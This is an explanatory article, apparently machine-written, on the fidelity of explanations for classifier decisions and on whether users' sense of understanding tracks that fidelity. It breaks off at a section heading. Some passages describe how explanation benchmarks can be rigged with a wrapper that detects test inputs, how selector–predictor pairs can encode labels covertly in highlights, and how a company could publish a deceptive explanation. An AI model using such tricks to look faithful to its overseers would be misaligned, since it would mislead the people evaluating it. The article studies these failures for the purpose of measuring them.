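# High-fidelity and low-fidelity explanations of classifier decisions, and how well users think they understand them

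## What is an explanation of a classifier's decision, and why might a false one satisfy people?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a loan request "likely to default" or "likely to repay". An explanation of a classifier's decision describes what led the program to its output, using words, colours, numbers or a diagram. Explainable AI is the field of computer science that works on such explanations, with the aim of making programs that learn from data intelligible to people. An explanation has high fidelity when it accurately reflects what drove the decision, and low fidelity when it does not. People can feel they understand a classifier after reading a false explanation, or still be confused after reading a true one, and researchers have run experiments to find out how much people's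 satisfaction depends on whether the explanation is true.

### A filter for offensive messages

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, built filters that a company could use to keep offensive messages off its social media pages, and tested them on users. They started from 4,324 tweets, half of them offensive, whose labels all the human annotators had agreed on. Training adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs match the human labels as closely as possible, so whatever the program has learned about offensiveness is stored in those numbers rather than in rules that someone wrote.

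With some programs a person can read the numbers. One of the filters used logistic regression, a method that gives each feature of the text a weight. If the features are single words, the filter computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. A score above zero means "offensive". Papenmeier and colleagues then set every positive weight to 1 and every negative weight to −1, which leaves little more than a tally of words for and against. With the word list in hand, anyone could check a decision on paper.

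Another of their filters was a convolutional neural network, which passes the text through layers of arithmetic in which a word's effect can depend on its neighbours. Its numbers are just as available, but they are almost useless to a reader. Researchers call such a program a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but have trouble understanding how one leads to the other. The usual cause is complexity, but Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) point out in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that secrecy is another, as with COMPAS, a proprietary program.

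Developers can either choose a model that is readable as it stands, or train whatever model works best and add an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. According to *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), readable models often have to be limited in complexity, and deep neural networks frequently perform better.

Whether a model is readable depends on its size as much as its type. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a strict test, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A logistic regression with thousands of weights fails this test, as does a very deep decision tree, and a compact neural network might do better than either. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on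 a random selection of the features, that outputs the trees' majority vote. One tree is easy to follow, but Chromik and colleagues used a forest of 100 and judged its behaviour as a whole unfeasible to understand, even though they gave it only seven columns of data.

A model's weights may mislead even when a person can read them. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

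### What users see

The simplest explanation in the experiments is a set of highlighted words. Papenmeier and colleagues coloured four words in each tweet, out of an average of 14 or 15, and showed the tweet alongside the filter's decision. A faithful highlight shows the reader which words mattered most, but not how they combined.

Feature contributions go further and put a number on each part of the input. The best-known method is SHAP, which borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the classifier's average output and splits the difference between that average and the output for this particular input among the features:

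output for this input = average output + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

If a filter's average output is a 50% probability of "offensive" and it gives one message 90%, SHAP might attribute +35 points to "idiot", +10 to "you" and −5 to "thanks", which add up to the 40-point difference. To calculate one word's share, SHAP considers adding the words in every possible order, measures how much the output changes when that word is added, and averages the changes. Programs usually approximate this because the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of words. The shares always add up to the difference, which makes the explanation look complete. But if "you" matters only when "idiot" is also present, the averaging turns that dependence into two separate numbers, and the reader cannot recover it from them. Chromik and colleagues showed contributions of this kind as shading in a table of loan requests.

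A small decision tree is a flowchart of questions, such as whether a message contains a word from a list and, if so, whether it addresses another user. Sometimes the tree is the classifier, so the explanation is the actual mechanism. In other cases it is a surrogate model, a simple model that developers train to imitate the outputs of a complicated one. The user then studies a flowchart that the complicated model doesn't contain, and how much they learn depends on how closely the surrogate imitates it.

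Highlighted words and SHAP values for one message are local explanations, which account for a single decision. A surrogate tree that covers all messages is a global explanation, which describes how the classifier behaves overall. Users easily generalize from local explanations to the classifier's overall behavior, often with little support. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, which marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Similarly, a user who sees "idiot" highlighted in three tweets may conclude that the filter always reacts to that word, but those explanations don't guarantee that it will in a fourth.

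### Plausible without being true

An explanation added after a decision comes from a second procedure, which can fail or be designed for the wrong goal without affecting the classifier. Lipton described a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another explains the strategy in words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so it learned what a sensible explanation sounds like. Lipton warned that its explanations may not reflect how the first model chooses actions, "however plausible they appear".

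He worried more broadly that developers who tune explanations until users are content may, on purpose or by accident, produce an algorithm that presents "misleading but plausible explanations". He compared this with college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Lipton argued that post-hoc explanations can carry useful information without reducing the classifier's accuracy. They are also the only kind people can give of their own decisions, since people may decide by one process and explain the decision by another. But he asked for evidence that a given explanation achieves a stated purpose, and there has been little evidence that post-hoc explanations are faithful. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reports that few have been consistently faithful, and that the fidelity of methods that rank input features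 by importance varies with the task and the model. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that faithful feature-importance explanations may be impossible to produce post hoc.

An explanation can also be accurate but impossible for people to understand. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* gives the example of one that describes the calculation in long lists of numbers. So a user's sense that an explanation is reasonable is poor evidence that it is true, and a user who has only the explanation has no obvious way to check it.

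### An empty reason at the copying machine

To explain why people might accept an explanation with nothing in it, Papenmeier and colleagues drew on an experiment that did not involve computers. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 adults using a library copying machine at the City University of New York. After someone had placed their papers on the machine, and just before they paid, an experimenter walked up and asked to go first with either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request, and others heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?", which has the form of a reason but conveys nothing, since anyone at a copying machine has to make copies. The psychologists called this "placebic" information. They counted the favour as small when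 the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large when the experimenter had more.

| What the person heard | Agreed, small favour | Agreed, large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Request with empty reason | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Request with real reason | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, though it should have worked no better than giving no reason if people were attending to its content. Langer and colleagues inferred that people were following a script, roughly "favour plus reason, so comply", without taking in the reason itself. For large favours, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, which they took to mean that people listen when they expect a request to take some effort. The real reason's advantage for large favours fell just short of the usual threshold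 for statistical significance.

The result became famous as the claim that any reason will do, which the data do not support. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pooled the small and large favours and got compliance rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the empty reason falls halfway between the other two. The striking contrast comes from the small favours alone, where 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason and 9 of 15 when given none. Gelman put that difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. He estimated that the empty reason's effect was 33 points larger for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19. He considers the experiment too noisy to establish either effect. Another weakness is that a favour counted as large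 partly because the other person had little to copy, which was not assigned at random.

Attempts to repeat the finding have not supported it. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, fewer people agreed to the request when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests they were listening to the reason. The other two included requests from the original experiment and failed to reproduce its results. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a fair reading of their own table but a much weaker claim than the popular one. Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy, describes a 2018 trial by Heino and colleagues, who sent teenagers text messages reminding them to wear a motion sensor. Adding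 a "because" clause made no reliable difference to how long they wore it.

The copying machine study provides little more than a hypothesis about explanations of classifiers. Four words coloured at random in a tweet have the form of a reason, much as "because I have to make copies" does, and a volunteer judging tweets in an online survey arguably has as little at stake as someone granting a small favour. But Langer and colleagues measured whether people stepped aside, and didn't ask them to say whether they understood anything.

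### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate how well they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it, an effect they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general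 overconfidence alone cannot explain it.

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes of this overconfidence, which Chromik and colleagues summarise. First, people overestimate how much they will be able to recall of what they have observed, because their mental picture does not match the thing itself. Second, a complex system has parts within parts, and someone who can name the top layer assumes they know how the whole works. Third, explanations have no clear end point. A person either knows the capital of Peru or does not, but it is hard to say what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain, and so hard to notice that one's own is incomplete. Fourth, people retrieve facts every day but rarely have to explain a mechanism, so they seldom find out that they can't.

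Chromik and colleagues, who later tested for the illusion among users of SHAP explanations, expected the first two causes to matter most for those users. A user who knows which features the classifier has access to, and whether they raised or lowered its output in a few cases, may feel they know how it reaches all its predictions. The same user may turn those cases into a general rule and not discover that it fails until they try to spell it out.

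The drop in ratings has replicated well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. It is less clear why ratings drop. The usual account is that explaining something exposes the gaps in one's knowledge of it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate six devices, explain one and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the other five, though struggling to explain a zipper is unlikely to reveal gaps in someone's knowledge of a speedometer. People may simply tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer, and this experiment had no group that explained nothing. Two later experiments included such a group, and explaining one thing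 still lowered people's ratings of others. A failed explanation seems to lower confidence broadly, so a fall in someone's rating after a test on a classifier need not show that they have found a particular gap in their knowledge of it.

What the first rating measures is also uncertain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people may answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry the sound. Similarly, a moderator who says they understand the filter may mean only that they know how to use it.

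None of the four causes requires the explanation to be true. Randomly coloured words, like well-chosen ones, give a reader parts to name and a picture to remember, and leave it unclear what a full account would look like. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that the illusion could grow when people believe a source knows more than it does, or mistake a shallow explanation from it for a deep one. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their inflated ratings before reading any explanation, and the one they read later was an expert's. Their experiments therefore could not show whether a false explanation inflates such ratings as much as a true one.

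## What does it mean for an explanation to have high or low fidelity?

Researchers need a way to measure fidelity before they can test whether false explanations satisfy people as well as true ones. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) notes that fidelity is also called "faithfulness" and "truthfulness".

Asking people to judge an explanation's fidelity is a poor way to measure it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that anyone who could see that an explanation was true of the classifier would already understand the classifier and wouldn't need the explanation. How well people perform a task with the explanation is also a poor measure. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would tend to accept the decisions with sensible-looking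 highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its decisions.

Researchers compute fidelity from the classifier's behaviour. They change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies, or they compare the classifier's outputs with those of a surrogate model. Both approaches test the classifier's reasoning only indirectly. A surrogate decision tree could match a filter's outputs by checking for the word "you", when the filter actually reacts to an insult that nearly always follows it. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, one assumption behind the field's tests is that models with the same outputs must reason in the same way.

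Fidelity is also a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the classifier leaves something out, so on some inputs it will not match the classifier's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to establish when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

### A faithful explanation of a bad classifier

A classifier's accuracy is the share of its outputs that match the truth, such as the labels given by human annotators. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the classifier, whether or not the classifier is right. A bad classifier can therefore have a perfectly faithful explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues trained a filter on swapped labels, so it was right about only 3% of the test tweets. A faithful highlight for that filter marks the words that led it to the wrong answer.

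Faithful explanations can also show that an accurate classifier relies on the wrong features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. Their explanation of one decision gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that looked more sensible but was less faithful would have hidden this reliance on headers.

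For surrogate models, the usual measure of fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the classifier give the same label:

surrogate fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[surrogate's label for xᵢ = classifier's label for xᵢ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the bracket equals 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses this formula for decision trees three levels deep. Replacing the classifier's label with the true label would make the formula measure the surrogate's accuracy.

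A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can be far apart. In *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021), surrogate trees matched their classifiers on about 92% of test inputs on average, but were right on only 81.9%, because the classifiers were right on 82.3%. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity either. Two programs that each get 82% of yes-or-no cases right could disagree on as many as 36% of them, if they never make the same mistake.

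### Keeping only the highlighted words

Highlighted words make no predictions of their own, so researchers give them back to the classifier. They delete or blank out everything else, run the classifier on what remains, and check whether the label stays the same:

label agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[label for the highlighted words of xᵢ = label for all of xᵢ]

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced this check as "post-hoc accuracy" in *Learning to Explain*. A neural network judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a second program, L2X, picked ten words from each review (the average length was 231 words). When they replaced all but those ten words with zeros, the network still gave its original label for over 90% of the reviews. Papenmeier and colleagues used the same check on their highlighted tweets.

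To judge whether 90% is impressive, we need to know what ten randomly chosen words would have scored, but the results table in *Learning to Explain* doesn't include that figure.

### The nine-word message

Some filters simply count the words for and against a label, like the one Papenmeier and colleagues made from logistic regression. If a nine-word message has six words for "offensive" and three against, its total is +3 and the filter labels it "offensive". The explanation highlights three of the nine words.

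If it highlights any three of the six offensive words, the reduced message scores +3 and the filter repeats its label every time. But now let a program choose the three words at random. There are 84 ways to choose three words from nine:

| Offensive words among the three | Number of draws | Total | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | +3 | Offensive |
| 2 | 45 | +1 | Offensive |
| 1 | 18 | −1 | Not offensive |
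| 0 | 1 | −3 | Not offensive |

The label stays the same in 65 of the 84 draws, or about 77%. The random highlights score this high even though they contain no information about how the filter works, because most of the words in an offensive message push the filter toward the same label. Random words also reproduced the filters' labels roughly three times in four in the tweets that Papenmeier and colleagues used.

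So a worthless explanation does not score zero, and a label agreement means little without the chance level beside it. One way to correct for chance is to calculate how much of the distance between the chance level and a perfect score the explanation covers:

corrected score = (label agreement − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

With a chance level of 77%, a label agreement of 90% becomes a corrected score of about 0.56.

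The chance level also changes with the length of the highlight and the mix of offensive and harmless words in the message. In the same message, one random word reproduces the label 67% of the time, and five random words do so 88% of the time. Seven random words always reproduce it, since at least four of them must be offensive. If the message had five offensive words and four harmless ones, three random words would reproduce the label only 60% of the time. Researchers therefore have to recalculate the chance level for each set of texts and each highlight length.

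Surrogate models have the same problem. If a filter labels 95% of messages "not offensive", a surrogate that gives every message that label has a fidelity of 95%. *DeforestVis* (2023) acknowledges that overall agreement may be an inadequate measure when one class is much more common than the other.

Label agreement also cannot distinguish, for a single message, between an explanation that shows only evidence for the label and one that includes some evidence against it. In the example, all 20 highlights made up of three offensive words get a perfect score, and so do the 45 with two offensive words and one harmless word.

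### Fidelity close to one input

A simple surrogate may be unable to imitate a complicated classifier everywhere, but still do so for inputs similar to the one a user is asking about. Ribeiro and colleagues call this local fidelity, and built a method called LIME around it. To explain one message, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model g, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, to the classifier's probabilities f. The fit minimises

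loss = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the altered copies, and π(z) is close to 1 for copies that resemble the original and falls towards 0 for those that don't. LIME also caps the number of words that g may use, so that a person can read the result. A low loss means that g tracks the classifier well near this message, though not necessarily elsewhere.

Whether an explanation counts as high-fidelity can depend on how close to the explained point fidelity is measured, and the right distance depends on the user's question. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network on points in a plane and chose 50 places where it was almost evenly split between two classes. He fitted a simple surrogate around each one, using widely scattered points. The squared gap between the network's probability and the surrogate's averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood,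 but 0.109 within a radius of 0.3 of the point being explained. Only about 4% of the scattered points land that close, so they hardly affect the overall average.

Burger also compared the surrogate with a reference that ignores the input and always gives the same probability, namely the network's average over the points used for fitting:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's average squared gap) / (reference's average squared gap)

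A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the network, and 0 means it does no better than a constant guess. The average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 close to the point. Despite the respectable overall score, a user who wanted to know why the network decided this particular case would have had an explanation only somewhat better than a constant guess.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

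Label agreement registers a change only when the label flips. A filter whose confidence falls from 99% to 51% still gives the same label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two measures that use the classifier's probability for its original label:

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(highlighted words only)

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

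A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning the classifier stays nearly as confident when given only the highlighted words, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning it loses confidence when those words are removed.

To apply these measures to the nine-word message, suppose the filter turns its total t into a probability with the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The whole message has a 95% probability of being offensive. Three offensive words alone also give 95%, so sufficiency is 0. Removing them leaves three words that count toward "offensive" and three that count against it, which gives a probability of 50%, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. Random highlights average 0.28 for sufficiency and 0.14 for comprehensiveness over all 84 possible draws.

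DeYoung and colleagues reported results for random highlights, and these differ widely between datasets. They averaged each score over highlights covering 1% to 50% of the text. On film reviews, random highlights got a sufficiency of 0.33, compared with 0.09 for LIME (lower is better). On a dataset of short sentence pairs, random highlights got 0.49. Highlights based on attention, the weights a neural network assigns to words as it processes them, did worse than chance on that dataset, scoring 0.58. Without the random baseline, a reader might have attributed this high score to the dataset.

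### Inputs unlike any the classifier has seen

All the measures that delete words share a weakness: nobody knows in advance how a classifier trained on whole tweets will respond to four disconnected words. If its confidence falls after a deletion, it may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may be reacting to a strange input. A fragment can also trigger a confident output for reasons that play no part in the classifier's decisions about real text.

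The problem also occurs with tables of numbers. Burger took five numerical columns from US census records and generated new records around real ones by adding random noise, as some explanation methods do. About 73% of the new records were impossible, for example because they had a negative capital gain. Most people have zeros in the capital gain and capital loss columns, so noise makes each of those columns negative about half the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better.

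Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far someone could exploit this. They wrapped a text classifier in a second program that detects whether an input is a whole text, a set of highlighted words or the remaining words. The program passes on the classifier's normal output for whole texts, but reports complete confidence in the label for highlighted words and none for the remaining words. This raises the classifier's fidelity scores sharply without changing its decisions or explanations for real texts.

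They reversed the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures and their sum is at most 1. On film reviews, wrapping the classifier raised the sum for random highlights from −0.05 to 0.77, while LIME highlights for the unwrapped classifier scored 0.37. Someone with a reason to make a classifier look well explained could therefore do so without improving any explanation. The increase required deliberate rigging, so it isn't evidence that ordinary scores are inflated.

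Retraining the classifier on cut-down inputs makes such inputs part of its training data, but as Hsia and colleagues point out, it also produces a different classifier from the one the user wanted to understand.

### Highlights that work as a code

Some explanation methods train a selector, a program that learns which parts of an input to highlight, together with a predictor that sees only those parts. Training rewards the pair when the predictor gets the label right. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that such a pair can predict labels correctly without highlighting anything relevant. The selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the label and encode it in the position of the highlight, which the predictor learns to decode.

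Their clearest case used images of handwritten digits and L2X, Chen and colleagues' method. Its selector and predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel out of 784, even though no single pixel shows whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. Jethani and colleagues then tested the same highlights with EVAL-X, an evaluator that had never learned the code because they trained it on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden. It identified 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Their own method, REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections and can highlight more than one pixel, scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

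The selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal blood level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector could use the troponin level to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then highlight only the one it chose. The predictor would do well, but the explanation would omit the troponin level, even though the choice depended on it.

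Retraining the classifier on highlighted inputs makes this problem worse, because the retrained classifier can also learn how the highlighting encodes the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same objection to tests that remove the important features and retrain on the rest, since the locations of the gaps can reveal the label. Hsia and colleagues devised two simple ways of encoding the label that get the best possible EVAL-X scores, so EVAL-X doesn't fully solve the problem either.

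This matters for the highlighted tweets because Papenmeier and colleagues used L2X to choose the words for two of their three filters. They checked the highlights with the filters themselves, which had not been trained alongside the selector and so could not have learned a code from it. Their check therefore avoided the failure that Jethani and colleagues found with the digits, but it still relied on feeding four-word fragments to filters trained on whole tweets.

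### Measures that disagree

Two reasonable measures of fidelity can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even when no one is gaming them. Suppose a filter gives the message "you idiot moron" a 95% probability of being offensive. It also gives 95% to "you idiot" and "you moron", but 70% to "idiot", "moron" and "idiot moron", and 10% to "you". One explanation of the filter's decision highlights "idiot" and another highlights "you".

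| Highlighted word | Probability, that word only | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without that word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 70% | 0.25 | 95% | 0 |
| "you" | 10% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.25 |

By sufficiency, "idiot" is the better explanation. By comprehensiveness it is "you", because the filter can fall back on "moron" when "idiot" is missing.

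Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from those numbers and the actual change when the input is altered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that reversals are common in practice, citing work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest on one measure was often ranked lowest on another. It recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

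Some of the evidence is more favorable to fidelity scores. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared methods for finding which database columns a neural network relies on. Three methods ranked the columns similarly and got similar fidelity scores, while a fourth ranked them differently and got different scores. The scores at least reflected real differences between explanations, although the study cautions that they measure usefulness for prediction "rather than exact content".

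Researchers have also begun to test the measures themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) builds on diagnosticity, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Diagnosticity is how often a measure gives the faithful explanation in a pair a better score than the unfaithful one. Random guessing would be right half the time. It is hard to know beforehand which explanation is faithful. Chan and colleagues used random explanations as the unfaithful ones, while the 2025 paper edits the models to create known differences between the explanations. Passing the random version of this test is good enough for a measure used only to contrast carefully chosen words with random ones, but a measure used to choose between two serious explanation methods needs a more demanding test.

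Another test is to scramble the classifier's internal numbers and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the classifier had learned. *Evaluating Explainability* describes this test and treats a changed explanation as a sign that it is tied to the classifier's workings. But randomly chosen highlights would also change each time they were generated, so the test misses some unfaithful explanations, and passing it is only weak evidence of fidelity.

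Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is not measurement error. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and highlighted words alone don't specify one. The highlighting might mean that these words were enough to produce the label, or that the classifier would have decided differently without them. For the same classifier, one of these claims can be true while the other is false.

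Their main example is the letter that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for such letters that uses the same averaging as SHAP. It would split the joint 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries instead. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

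Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in other cases. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so this method attributes the penalty to neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating an explanation must state how they interpret it and justify that interpretation by the explanation's purpose.

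## In what different ways can an explanation be untrue?

Explanations with the same low fidelity score can leave users with very different beliefs. For example, a moderator who reads an explanation of a message filter may learn nothing about the filter, form a roughly correct picture that fails for one kind of message, or form a convincing picture that is wrong throughout.

### Faults in explaining one filter

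Suppose the filter labels "get off my seat you idiot" as offensive, and the explanation highlights "off" and "my", which a program picked at random. The highlighting contains no information about the filter, but it doesn't suggest any particular false belief either. After several messages, the user might notice that the highlighted words follow no pattern.

An oversimplified explanation is right about most messages. Suppose the filter flags insults except when people insult themselves, as in "I'm such an idiot". A surrogate tree with a single question, whether the message contains an insult, matches the filter on all other messages. A user who studies this tree will predict most labels correctly but get every self-insult wrong. Adding a second question would fix the tree but make it longer to read.

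An explanation can also leave out the reasons against a decision. In "thanks for the lift, you lovely idiot", the filter may give "idiot" only slightly more weight than "thanks" and "lovely" together. Highlighting only "idiot" is accurate but incomplete. The user may conclude that the filter assigned the label with high confidence, and wouldn't guess that one more friendly word could reverse it.

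The user may also turn a true local explanation into a false general rule. If the filter reacted to "sick" in "you make me sick", the user may conclude that it always reacts to that word, even though it ignores "sick" in "what a sick goal". In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) argue that most methods in the field produce explanations that are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading".

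An explanation is more seriously wrong when it gives a plausible reason that the classifier never used. For example, a filter might learn to react to the "@" sign because most of the abusive tweets in its training data addressed someone by name. An explanation that highlights "idiot" in "@tom you idiot" looks right, so the user will expect the filter to recognise insults. They will discover the mistake only when a tweet contains one feature without the other, as in "@anna happy birthday".

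Rudin (2018) gives a real case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. US courts use COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this did not follow. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can reproduce many outputs of a program that uses only age and criminal history.

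A company whose filter also removed complaints about the company could exploit this by publishing a tree that mentions only insults, since angry complaints often contain them. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) proposes measuring such deception by comparison with an honestly trained model, explained with a standard method such as SHAP. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) also counts cases where technical limits, users' biases or an organisation's priorities mislead people unintentionally. The user sees the same screen whether or not the deception is intended. But a deceiver can choose which decisions to misrepresent, so a few mismatches may do more damage than many scattered ones, and they would barely change an average score.

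### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) divides fidelity into soundness and completeness. Soundness is how truthful each element of an explanation is about the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. The one-question tree is unsound because the filter does not use that one question to decide. The highlight on "idiot" that leaves out the friendly words is sound but incomplete. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that completeness matters mostly for explanations of single cases or groups of cases, since users may want to apply what they learn to similar ones.

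A sound explanation can leave out so much that it explains nothing. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Highlighting the word "sick" has the same problem if the colour doesn't show whether the word counted for or against the label.

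To see how the two properties affect users, Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender. It compared each participant's favourite artists with the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm, and picked new artists from the most similar listeners. A classifier made of 100 decision trees then predicted which of those artists' songs the participant would like. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, heard up to eight songs and received explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the program had recommended it.

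Everyone got a full list of the song features the program could use, such as tempo and loudness. The other sheets differed between four groups:

| Soundness / completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Other information | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | A sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty, a flowchart of the whole process | Three of the four highest scores |
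| Medium / medium | One tree imitating the 100 | 10 similar listeners, certainty | Mostly among the lowest |
| High / low | A sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the lowest |
| Low / high | A tree with one question | 15 similar listeners, certainty, flowchart | Second-highest average |

The understanding score was the number of correct statements a participant made about the program minus the number of incorrect ones, rescaled from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the program used and 4.6 that it didn't. The other participants named an average of 4.3 that it used and 6.3 that it didn't.

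Soundness had no such benefit by itself. People who saw the real trees expressed more than twice as much uncertainty as the others, and fewer of them understood how the program chose artists. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the complicated sheet took up their attention. But the experiment had no group with low soundness and low completeness, so everyone who saw the least sound explanation also had the flowchart, which explained how the program chose artists. Having the flowchart could by itself account for their better understanding and make soundness look harmful. With only four or five people in each group, the results are suggestive at most.

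Participants judged separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, but gave nearly the same answer to both, with an average difference of 1.5 on a 21-point scale. They could tell that something was wrong with the one-question tree, and three people who saw it gave the lowest combined ratings in the study. One couldn't understand why the program kept going back to loudness. But they also rated their explanations as incomplete, although these were among the most complete. Every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, despite having the full list of features.

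### True of the classifier, or convincing to a reader

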